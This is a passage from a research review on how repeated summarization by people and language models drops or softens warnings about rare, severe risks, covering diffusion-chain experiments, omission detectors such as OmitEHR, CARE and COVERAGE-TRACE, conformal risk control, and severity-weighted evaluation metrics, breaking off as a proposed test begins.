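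In one story, a young woman flying to Australia is moved to business class, a positive event, and sits near a man with a nasty cold, a negative one. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative events than the positive ones. It also tended to resolve ambiguous events negatively, such as when a man took an old woman's bag and could have been either helping her or stealing it.

The experiment closest to a risk report used descriptions of consumer products. One statement about a running shoe warned that its strap could cause sprained ankles. Others said that the fabric might smell or described how the company customized the shoe. The model kept statements about threats more often than other statements, by about 52 percentage points, which was by far the largest effect in the five experiments. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so one summary was enough to produce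 the bias.

People behave similarly to AI systems when they pass on risk information, although they also bring their own opinions. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

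The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information across the conversations. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them, and three reached the end, all distorted. After the first two positions, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step.

The overall impression lasted better than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues separately counted sentences that made triclosan sound dangerous (negative) or safe (positive). They fitted a curve of the form p⁻ᵉ to each count, where p is the position in the chain and e was 0.62 for negative sentences and 0.96 for positive ones. On those curves, the tenth person produced 24% as many negative sentences as the first but only 11% as many positive ones, so the conversation grew more alarming on balance.

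Listeners adjusted their opinions to the balance of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues model this as

α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀),

where α₀ and α are a listener's sense of danger before and after, from 0 to 1, σ is the share of negative sentences among those that took a side, and s is the strength of the influence, estimated at 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.58. That listener then becomes the next speaker, and people who saw more danger tended to drop more of the reassurance.

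The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, averaging 0.65. In the researchers' simulations, a group that started out unworried usually became even less worried as the message was passed on. The same process could therefore have weakened a warning among people who expected good news, as NASA's managers did about the foam.

### Whether the findings conflict

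The table sets the three experiments side by side.

| | Moussaïd and colleagues | Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Ghafouri and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | People talking in pairs | ChatGPT-3, January 2023 version | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Source | Articles on triclosan | Stories and product descriptions | Short articles, arguments and posts |
| Length of chain | Up to 10 people | Generally 3 steps | 100 steps |
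| Repeats | 15 chains | 5 per experiment | 100 per text |
| Task | Open conversation | Summarize and shorten | Share the important parts |
| What lasted longest | Negative impressions | Threats, negative events and gossip | Names of places, sums of money, a moderate tone |

ChatGPT kept threats and Gemini toned down strong feelings. These results are compatible because the threats in the product test were calmly worded. A model could keep every sentence like the one about sprained ankles and still turn an anxious post into a hopeful one.

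Summaries may also keep a vivid threat as a topic but lose its probability, conditions and evidence. The dam warning might reach the official as "the dam is stable but faces an overtopping risk". The official would know about the risk, but not how likely it was or that somebody should test the gate.

The argument about campus speakers best supports this idea. According to the original text, past events had led to violent confrontations and universities had limited security. In the final version, this was reduced to the words "Physical Safety" in a list of four "pillars". Yet people who read that version rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.43 versus 4.00 out of 5). Ratings of free speech and educational value differed little between the two groups.

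The library article fits this pattern. The councilman's objections made up about 21% of the original words, and the corresponding warning made up about 28% of the final version that readers saw, even though its source was gone and its evidence was distorted. In the human chains, too, most of the facts about triclosan disappeared while the sense of danger persisted.

Other data count against the idea that warnings survive better than other content. Across all 100 library chains, the article's claims, including the councilman's doubt about the timeline, were among the first details lost. In the campus text, the safety argument kept 29% of its key terms and the free speech argument kept 27%, so the argument about danger had little advantage over another strong argument. Moussaïd and colleagues found that facts about side effects disappeared at much the same rate as personal anecdotes and other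 information.

None of the three experiments tracked the parts of a warning separately. The sentence about the running shoe said that the strap could cause sprained ankles "when used for activities other than running", a useful condition for somebody who only runs. Acerbi and Stubbersfield report how well threats survived, but not whether this condition did.

The instructions may also explain part of the difference. In the product test, ChatGPT was passing on information for a friend who wanted to buy the shoe, which is a good reason to mention injuries. Gemini was told only that another AI agent would read its message. Describing the reader's decision may have helped in the tests on company filings, so passing the purpose along with the text at each step might preserve more warnings.

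It is also unclear how these findings apply to tail risks. The examples included sprained ankles and late libraries, which are not catastrophic, and the harms of triclosan, which were uncertain rather than known to be rare.

### Merging sources that disagree

Real systems often combine several documents at each step, so a warning has to survive even when most of the documents don't contain it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. Critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting, in about 40% of the films.

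The researchers first asked models to merge all the reviews of a film into one summary. Then they tried a method that separates the merging from the writing:

1. A model reduces each review to a list of verdicts, such as "plot: good, pacing: bad".
2. A formula finds the set of verdicts that disagrees as little as possible with all the lists taken together.
3. A language model turns the merged verdicts into prose without seeing the reviews.

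GPT-4.1 graded the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria. The table gives the scores for showing where the critics disagreed.

| Model | Merging the reviews directly | Merging the verdicts first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The two Llama models obscured the disagreement or produced broken summaries. Size alone doesn't explain their failure, since the small Qwen model did as well as GPT-5. Merging the verdicts first, in a separate step, greatly improved the Llama models' summaries but made GPT-5's worse. Aghaebe and colleagues read summaries of 50 films themselves and found that GPT-5's direct summaries separated majority and minority views most systematically.

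This is encouraging for minority opinions, but less so for a lone warning. The formula in the second step chooses the verdicts ω that minimize

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)),

where Kᵢ is one reviewer's list, d counts how far ω departs from it, and f combines the distances. Suppose f simply adds them up. If nine engineers judge a gate sound and one thinks it could fail, the verdict "sound" has a total distance of 1 and "could fail" has a distance of 9. The formula picks "sound", and the language model that writes the summary never learns about the tenth engineer.

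Another grading criterion was how accurately a summary reflected how common each opinion was. That is reasonable for films, where one critic's dislike of the plot is a matter of taste, but not for a dam if the one engineer in ten who raises a concern is the only one who inspected the gate.

### Shortening, repetition and real chains

The longest chains here are far longer than most real ones, but much of the change came early. Half the hedges in the library article were gone after one step, and ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first of three steps. A warning passed through a real chain of three systems could lose much of its qualifying language but keep the names and sums of money that make a text look well informed.

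Ghafouri and Ferrara did not ask a model to cut the library article to 50 words in a single step, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from repeated summarizing and how much from the short length.

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) tested repeated summarizing with people in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. Crowd workers shortened 16 medical abstracts from about 2,000 characters to 64 in five steps, each starting from the previous summary. Other workers shortened the original abstracts directly to each of the same lengths. At a given length, the step-by-step summaries stated the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct ones. Repeated summarizing did more harm to the conclusion than to minor details about the participants.

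In one example, researchers found that coffee drinkers died more often, but that the association reversed once they accounted for smoking and other factors. This qualification became harder to follow with each summary, and the last one contradicted the researchers' conclusion.

Workers who started from the best of the previous summaries preserved most kinds of facts about as well as those who worked from the original, but they still did worse on the conclusion. Summaries that kept more of the original key phrases also lost fewer facts in later steps, which is a reason to copy a warning's exact words early in the chain.

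Repetition can distort a text even when nobody shortens it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item, translated through Thai, originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the text had a bus as the offender, and by the hundredth, it described a small car receiving compensation after an explosion.

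The French chain caused much less distortion than the Thai chain. Adding a second model to the French chain gave slightly worse results than using either model alone, so mixing systems does not necessarily cancel out errors. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature reduced the distortion, although temperature had mixed effects in the single-step tests on scientific findings.

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe their chains as deleting information without replacing it. That fits most of the library results, but one post about a new job is an exception. In the original, the writer was moving to Seattle, and 15 March was the last day at the old company. The final version made 15 March the first day at the new company and added that the writer was looking for housing near a light rail line, although the original had not mentioned housing or trains.

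These experiments used one model, one temperature setting and only a few short texts. Other models may lose different information, and longer documents give a model more to choose from. None of the AI chains let a later model consult the original, though many working systems could allow this. An AI system could also attach the engineers' own paragraph about the spillway gate to every summary of the dam report, as the nurses did with their printed sheet, but none of these experiments tested this.

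## Software that looks for missing information

Some software compares a summary with its source and lists important content the summary lacks. Researchers released three such detectors in 2026. OmitEHR learns what is important from summaries written by doctors, CARE uses a language model to judge importance, and COVERAGE-TRACE needs someone to specify a fact to look for. Their developers tested them mostly on medical texts and meeting transcripts, and none separately measured how well the software finds unlikely, severe risks.

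### Why a missing fact is hard to find

If a summary of the dam report says that the drains are blocked, a checker can look up the drains in the report and find that they run clear. But if the summary never mentions the spillway gate, the checker has no statement to look up and must first work out that the gate belonged in the summary. A detector therefore has to judge whether each piece of the source is important and whether the summary covers it.

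Language models struggle to find missing information even when they don't have to judge its importance. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and asked what had been removed. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When the researchers added lines instead, the three models they tested this way scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on computer code.

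Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, because a gap contains no word to relate to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average, but a detector would already have to know where the gap is to insert one. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so the loss of a single warning may be especially hard to detect.

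Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in a newer setting. They removed one fact from each of 293 medical notes and added or altered something in 202 others. A model then scored each flawed note and an intact version against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the instructions, it ranked the flawed note lower for 79 to 94% of the additions and alterations, but for only 50 to 63% of the omissions. Guessing would achieve 50%. Telling the model to look for omissions and averaging eight answers helped only slightly.

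Guessing can make a model look better at finding missing information than it is. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three models corrected answer lists that contained planted errors. The two smaller models found 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest found 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per list that was already complete.

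For the medical notes, the most effective change was to have a program first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. This method ranked 79% of the omission pairs correctly. Each check was about a specific fact, so the model had something to search for. How well the method works depends on what goes on the list, which differs among the three detectors.

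### OmitEHR learns from past summaries

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built their list from doctors' past choices. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a "brief hospital course", a short account of the main events of the stay. The researchers collected 5,000 stays at a large academic medical center, with 2.9 million sentences of notes, and trained their system as follows:

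1. A language model compares each sentence in the notes with the doctor's account and labels its content as absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated.
2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict the probability that a doctor would include a sentence's content.

When an AI system summarizes a new stay, OmitEHR checks its work:

1. The smaller model scores every sentence in the patient's notes and keeps the 100 highest.
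2. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the 100.
3. The software shows the reader the sentences that the summary does not cover.

In symbols, the sentences it shows are

O = Top₁₀₀(S; f) ∩ {s : c(s) = 0},

where S is the set of sentences in the notes, f is the predicted probability that a doctor would include each one, and c(s) is 0 if the content of sentence s is absent from the AI summary.

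Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries. They did the same for a rival system in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, judged importance.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

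OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, so a hospital could afford to run it on every discharge.

The review shows how many flagged omissions were real, but not how many real omissions OmitEHR missed. Clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each stay to find that out. The limit of 100 candidates guarantees some misses. The labels marked 37% of sentences as reflected in the doctor's account, or about 215 in a stay of average length. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of a stay's marked sentences.

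For a tail risk, the larger problem is that the model learned to predict whether a doctor would mention something, not how much harm leaving it out could do. Mrs Okafor, the thyroid patient, might bleed into her neck overnight, but a brief hospital course describes what has already happened. If doctors rarely mention such risks there, the model will learn to rank them low. This is a realistic worry, because clinicians often leave contingency plans out of handoffs even when there is a heading for them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not contain all the important information.

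Encouragingly, a sentence's position in the record and how often it recurred barely helped predict whether a doctor included it. A detector that imitates doctors therefore doesn't necessarily disadvantage a warning that appears only once, in the middle of a long record.

OmitEHR is also likely to miss softened warnings. It treats a source sentence as covered if the sentence supports something in the summary, even when it adds a number or a time that the summary lacks. If applied to the dam report, it could treat "overtopping is possible" as covering the sentence that puts the chance at 1 in 200 a year. A quarter of the sentences it checked in the 25 stays fell into this middle category.

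### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Any detector that scores sentences needs a threshold. One that is too strict hides real omissions, and one that is too loose makes the reader go through most of the source again. Developers often choose a threshold by habit or by performance on past examples. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed a method that instead chooses a threshold that keeps the average error below a stated limit. The method works even if the scores are poor, but it then flags more sentences.

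Suppose that someone has read 99 reports with their AI summaries and marked every important omission. A detector gives each source sentence a score from 0 to 1, and flags the sentences that score at least 1 − λ. Raising λ makes the detector more cautious, so it flags more sentences and never misses more omissions. Let R(λ) be the share of omissions that it misses, averaged over the n = 99 reports, and let α be the limit, here 10%. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

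(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With invented results for four settings, the calculation looks like this:

| λ | Lowest score flagged | Average share missed, R(λ) | Adjusted share | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 30% | 30.7% | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 16% | 16.8% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% | 9.9% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4% | 5.0% | Yes |

The rule picks 0.5, which flags fewer sentences than 0.7 and still meets the limit.

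The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible next report, one in which the detector misses every omission. To see why this is enough, suppose someone had also marked the 100th report and chosen the smallest λ that kept the plain average over all 100 within 10%. That λ could not be larger than the rule's, because the rule already counts every omission in the 100th report as missed. If the new report comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected share of missed omissions at that λ is at most 10%. The rule's λ is at least as cautious, so its expected share is no higher.

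Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software could miss. Over 1,000 trials, it missed 9.87% on average. The result holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a hospital could not set the threshold on radiology reports and rely on it for discharge summaries.

### CARE asks a model what matters

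*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medical summaries. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance (essential, relevant or not relevant) and five times for coverage (covered, partly covered or omitted). The software averages the ratings and shows the reader every source sentence that scores high enough on importance and low enough on coverage.

CARE uses conformal risk control to flag false statements, where there is one threshold to set. Omissions need two thresholds, one for importance and one for coverage. When the researchers set the importance threshold alone and then added a coverage threshold, the software missed 19 to 50% of omissions on average, well above their limit of 15%. For omissions they therefore use a related method, Learn-Then-Test:

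1. Before looking at any results, the researchers put 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious.
2. They test each pair in turn on documents with known omissions. A pair passes if there is strong statistical evidence that it misses no more than 15% of omissions on average.
3. They stop at the first pair that fails.
4. From the pairs that passed, they choose the one that shows readers the fewest sentences.

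With 95% probability, the chosen pair keeps the average share missed at or below 15%.

In tests on five kinds of document, CARE missed between 2% and 10% of omissions on average. It achieved this partly by flagging a lot of text, including 62 to 72% of all sentences for the three kinds with long sources. One set of hospital notes averaged 359 sentences, and CARE flagged 236 of them, so a doctor would still have to read about two-thirds of the notes.

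Even so, it may help a careful reviewer. In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, clinicians working alone found 50% of the omissions. With CARE, the clinicians and the software together found 79%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that the clinicians found themselves rose to 60%, but that increase could be due to chance.

CARE would flag a tail risk only if GPT-5-mini's ratings of it passed two thresholds, one for importance and one for gaps in coverage. The thresholds can be low. For one set of hospital stays, three ratings of "relevant" out of five were enough to pass the first, and a single rating of "partly covered" was enough to pass the second. CARE could therefore flag a softened warning as well as a missing one. But if the model usually rates a remote complication "not relevant", the software hides it, however deadly it is.

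A second model may miss the same information as the first, since language models learn from similar text. But in the earlier study of salience, GPT-4o's direct ratings of importance agreed with experts better than the priorities in its summaries did. A model that left the spillway gate out of a summary might still rate the sentence about it as relevant when asked.

The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as an omission. To set the thresholds, Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label the important sentences in each document, using a human-written summary as a guide. If that summary left out a warning, GPT-5 could label the warning unimportant, and CARE could miss it without breaking the limit. CARE can therefore repeat omissions in the summaries used to set its thresholds, much as OmitEHR can repeat those in the past summaries it learns from. On a sample of 15 consultations labeled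 by clinicians, CARE missed 7% of the omissions marked by one clinician and 21% of those marked by another.

### COVERAGE-TRACE changes one fact

COVERAGE-TRACE does not judge importance at all. Karkehabadi and colleagues designed it to test whether a summary depends on one chosen fact, in these steps:

1. A person or another program chooses a fact in the source, such as the 1-in-200 chance of overtopping.
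2. The software makes up to three altered copies of the source, with the fact changed to, say, 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000.
3. A language model calculates how probable the existing summary would be if it were summarizing the original source, and then how probable it would be for each altered copy.
4. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably omits the fact.

A summary that mentions "about 1 in 200 a year" becomes less probable when the source gives a different figure. A summary about clear drains should be about as probable as before. For a summary S of T tokens s₁, …, s_T and a source X, the software measures the average log-probability per token,

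ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

and calculates the drop for each altered copy X′,

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

It averages Δ over the copies, and a small average suggests an omission.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, with only one summary in each pair containing the chosen fact. They report the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen incomplete summary a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the range across four small models.

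| What the software changed in the source | Score |
|---|---|
| The chosen fact, once | 0.713–0.779 |
| The chosen fact, up to three times, with the results averaged | 0.764–0.825 |
| A fact belonging to a different summary | 0.533–0.553 |
| Unrelated text, which it deleted | 0.493–0.527 |
| The chosen fact, once, after adjustment for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The third and fourth rows are good evidence that the method responds to the chosen fact rather than to just any change in the source. The last row is less favourable. The researchers also reworded each fact without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "simple" with "straightforward". This should not affect a method that measures meaning, but the summaries' probabilities still changed. Subtracting that change removed more than half of the method's advantage over guessing for all four models. Four pairs had no usable paraphrase,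 so the two sets of results cover slightly different summaries, but this can hardly explain such a large fall.

COVERAGE-TRACE could catch the loss of a tail risk if someone chooses the right fact. It did best on quantities, scoring 0.888 compared with 0.766 for qualifications, so it might be better at noticing a lost probability than a lost condition about the gate, though these subsets had only 20 and 24 pairs. It had trouble with vague wording, and in one example it failed to distinguish a summary that said "two years" from one that said "several years". The tests used at most 3,500 characters of each source, which is roughly one or two pages of the forty-page dam report.

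Someone who already knows about the flood can usually check for it by reading the summary. The method would be more useful if the engineers marked the warning in their report and software checked every later summary for it. OmitEHR and CARE can find a fact that nobody marked, but only if they score it as important.

### How an average can hide every tail risk

CARE is the only one of the three with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee protects a rare warning less than it seems to. Suppose an AI summary leaves out 20 important things, including a flood warning, and a detector is allowed to miss 10% of omissions on average, or two of the 20. The detector can miss the flood warning and one other item every time and stay within the limit.

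Let m be the share of ordinary omissions that the detector misses, and t the share of tail risks. If every summary omits 19 ordinary items and one tail risk, the average share missed is

(19m + t) / 20.

If the detector misses every tail risk (t = 1), the result stays within 0.10 as long as m is at most 1/19, or about 5%. A detector that finds 95% of ordinary omissions but no tail risks would therefore pass.

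If fewer documents contain a tail risk, the failure is even harder to see. Suppose only one summary in 50 omits a tail risk, along with 19 other things. Missing the tail risk every time would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall average miss rate. A detector misses whatever it scores low, so one that undervalues unlikely events could miss the same kind of warning in every report.

On the long hospital notes, CARE missed 9% of omissions on average, but it left at least one omission hidden in 94% of the documents. Bedi and colleagues chose to limit the average share missed so that a single missed sentence would not make a long document count as a failure. That is sensible for routine details, but for the dam official, missing the one sentence about the flood would be a complete failure. The researchers note that a guarantee against missing anything would require readers to go through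 much more of the source.

The same problem arises wherever rare cases are averaged with common ones. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes it in factory inspection, where software could miss a rare defect every time and still meet its overall error limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes it in groups of questions to language models, where an overall threshold can work perfectly for the majority group but exceed the error limit in a minority group without any sign of the failure.

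### Separate guarantees for severe warnings

One remedy is to set a separate limit for severe warnings, using only documents whose summaries omitted one, so that ordinary omissions could no longer hide the tail risks. However, it is difficult to find enough such documents.

Even if a detector catches every severe omission in n test documents, conformal risk control adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimated risk to allow for the next document. It therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 documents to meet a risk limit of α. Learn-Then-Test, which gives 95% confidence, needs enough documents that (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that one summary in 200 omits a severe warning.

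| Severe omissions the detector may miss | Minimum cases, conformal risk control | Minimum cases, Learn-Then-Test | Documents to read for Learn-Then-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 59,800 |

These are minimums, and a single miss in the test cases would raise them. Experts would also have to read the source documents closely, because labels based on ordinary summaries could leave out the warnings in question. Researchers could reduce this reading by planting severe warnings in documents, but the planted warnings would have to resemble real ones.

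With too few cases, both methods flag everything, which is safe but useless. When Bedi and colleagues tried to set CARE's thresholds with 15 documents, the software had to show readers the entire source. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* reports a similar difficulty with separate thresholds for rare defects. It instead limits the average error across groups of items and gives severe defects more weight. If severe and ordinary omissions each counted for half of the average, missing every severe one would produce an error of at least 50%, which would be obvious. But if one group combined floods, fires and drug reactions, its error would still be an average, which could hide a detector's failure on floods alone.

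Fox and colleagues take a simpler approach without a guarantee. Their program grades the severity of each fact in the transcript before it checks the note, then flags the note if any critical fact is missing. They compared this rule with a coverage score that averages the same checks. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so one missing fact barely affected the score. At a false alarm rate of 2.1% on complete notes, the critical-fact rule found 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while the coverage score found 7.6%.

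On a larger set of notes, the rule caught 39.7% of critical omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt that told a model to list the facts and let it reason caught 58.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. The removed facts included an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. This is close to a tail risk, because the omission may not matter unless a doctor later prescribes the drug, which could then be dangerous. But many of the other critical facts were ordinary findings, so the percentages don't show how well either method would do on unlikely events.

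The rule depends on reliable severity grades. Without written criteria, two leading models agreed on severity little more often than chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, agreement rose to 0.66, although that test used different models and more facts. A hospital that cared about remote complications could write them into the criteria, much as I-PASS gives contingency plans their own heading.

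The rule also missed every omission in which the fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. In one example, an examination finding was missing from the examination section but still cited in the doctor's overall impression. A program that checks whether a fact is present will usually pass such a note.

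## How to measure the loss of unlikely but severe warnings

Most developers of omission detectors and most people who grade AI summaries count a missing test result and a missing warning of disaster in the same total. No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to score the loss of unlikely, severe warnings separately. A hospital choosing a summarizer therefore can't find out whether the tool loses one such warning in a hundred or one in three. Some benchmarks come close, and researchers could build such a test largely from those benchmarks' methods.

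### The nearest existing tests

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured lost warnings in answers to everyday questions. Each of the 100 scenarios has two or three critical items, which are facts that change the user's decision or protect the user. In one scenario, a person with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. An answer fails if it leaves out that running a generator in a garage can fill the house with carbon monoxide. That danger resembles a tail risk, but the benchmark doesn't sort its items by likelihood, and the models answered from general knowledge rather than summarizing a document.

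Radiologists have the most detailed severity scores. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) compare an AI-written report on a scan with a radiologist's report, finding by finding. They sort findings into four tiers, from critical to routine, and calculate recall (the share of the radiologist's findings that the AI report conveys) separately for the critical and urgent ones. A test of summaries could copy this method directly. However, a radiology finding usually describes a condition the patient already has, such as a collapsed lung, while a tail risk probably won't happen.

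Other medical benchmarks score advice. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, rates the harm of omissions from 0 to 4 in 60 clinical scenarios and multiplies each rating by a weight for the clinical stakes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) argues that safety needs its own test because reviewing a sample of answers cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. Across the AI systems in that study, up to 24.6% of cases had recommendations that could cause severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). Unlike a summarizer, which usually has the omitted warning in its input, a model that gives incomplete advice may lack the missing fact.

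### What common scores reward

Suppose the engineers who inspected the dam also list what could go wrong in the coming year. The expected loss from each problem is its probability multiplied by its cost.

| Event | Chance | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete repair | 60% | $10 million | $6 million |
| Pump failure | 20% | $15 million | $3 million |
| Flood | 0.5% | $4 billion | $20 million |

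Suppose one summary mentions the repair and the pump, and another mentions the repair and the flood. The second would be much more useful to the official responsible for the dam, but it doesn't score higher on the usual metrics.

The oldest of these scores, *ROUGE* (2004), count the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. Suppose a person wrote "The dam faces a small chance of a severe flood". The machine summary "The dam faces no chance of a severe flood" would match eight of the ten words, even though it contradicts the warning. "Water could pour over the crest and drown the town" conveys the danger but would match only "the".

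Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, tested word-overlap scores on 30 sets of radiology reports that three specialists had ranked. One version of ROUGE agreed with the specialists on two of the 30. The researchers' own severity-weighted score agreed on all 30, but they had also designed the cases. Word-overlap scores remain popular even where severity matters most. *Trustworthy Summarization via Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Awareness in Large Language Models* presents a summarizer for high-risk settings but evaluates it on news articles with these scores. The summarizer's ROUGE-1 score of 50.3, against 48.1 for the next best system, doesn't show whether it kept more warnings.

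Faithfulness scores avoid the problem with paraphrase, but they can't penalize omissions. *CHI* (2026) gives the example of a bank that reports higher revenue and sets aside $1.5 billion for bad loans because it fears a recession. A summary that mentions only the revenue would pass every faithfulness check.

Recall of atomic facts does penalize silence, but it treats all facts alike. Both dam summaries contain two of the three events, so both score 67%. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight the facts instead. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the researchers calculate

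importance = α · relevance + β · centrality,

where α and β set the balance between the two. Weighted recall is then the total importance of the facts in the text, divided by the total importance of all the facts. A model might well give the flood high ratings, but the formula has no term for what a flood would cost.

### The Pyramid method

The Pyramid method weights each piece of content by the number of people who include it when they summarize the same source. Annotators identify the pieces that the summaries share, even when the wording differs. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, give an example from six summaries of an industrial espionage case. An executive's move from General Motors to Volkswagen appears in all six, so it has a weight of 6, while the date of the move, March 1993, appears in three and has a weight of 3. The method is named for the shape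 of the results, with a few pieces at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person did.

A new summary's score is

P = D / Max,

where D is the total weight of the pieces it contains and Max is the highest total possible with the same number of pieces. Suppose four of the official's colleagues summarize the dam report. All four mention the repair, three mention the pump and one mentions the flood. The maintenance summary scores (4 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 100%, and the flood summary scores (4 + 1) / (4 + 3) = 71%. A developer who trained a model to raise this score would be teaching it to leave out the flood.

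This design is sensible for general readers, because people disagree about what matters and agreement is a reasonable guide. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the writers are equally capable. If all four writers had designed spillways, the flood would probably have a weight of 4. But expertise isn't always enough, as the hospital interns' handoffs showed.

The method also works with other weights. Nenkova and colleagues chose a simple count because it seemed the most natural, but other weights can change a summary's score. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses the pyramid approach to weight atomic facts in long answers. A tester could instead weight each fact by the harm that leaving it out would cause.

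### Weighting warnings by cost

Cost-weighted recall does this. For a source with several warnings, it is

R = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢkᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of event i, xᵢ is its cost, and kᵢ is 1 if the summary keeps the warning and 0 if it doesn't. The three dam events have a total expected loss of $29 million. The maintenance summary covers $9 million of it, or 31%, and the flood summary covers $26 million, or 90%.

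These scores depend heavily on the flood's probability. The engineers have moderate confidence in their estimate, which means the true probability could be ten times higher or lower. The table shows how both summaries score across that range and with several other weights.

| How the score weights each event | Maintenance summary | Flood summary |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 67% | 67% |
| Pyramid count | 100% | 71% |
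| Expected loss, flood at 1 in 200 | 31% | 90% |
| Expected loss, flood at 1 in 20 | 4% | 99% |
| Expected loss, flood at 1 in 2,000 | 82% | 73% |
| Severity tiers | 50% | 75% |
| Cost alone | 0.6% | 99.6% |

The maintenance summary scores from 4% to 82% on expected loss, depending on the flood's probability, so a single figure would be misleading. But people who disagree about the probability may still agree about which summary is better. The flood summary scores higher as long as the flood's expected loss exceeds the pump's $3 million, which it does at any probability above about 1 in 1,300. The engineer who thinks 1 in 200 is too low and the colleagues who disagree would therefore choose the same summary.

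Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage also applies to expected loss, and the $4 billion must either include a price for human lives or leave them out. Severity tiers avoid this arithmetic. The row in the table uses two of the weights that Baharoon and colleagues use for radiology findings: 1 for urgent findings (here, the flood) and 0.5 for findings that need action but are not urgent (here, the repair and the pump). Experts can agree on a tier more easily than on a dollar figure. But the flood counts for only twice as much as the repair, even though it costs 400 times as much.

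Weighting warnings by severity alone gives too much weight to very unlikely disasters. If a report mentioned a one-in-a-billion meteor strike, a summary could score nearly 100% by covering only that strike.

Testers should first publish the unweighted loss rates for each combination of likelihood and severity, because every weighting hides a judgment. They could then add a weighted score, with a range of probabilities, for readers who need one number.

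### A proposed test

This section proposes a method that nobody appears to have run in full. It applies to any document about risk, and the dam report is the example here.

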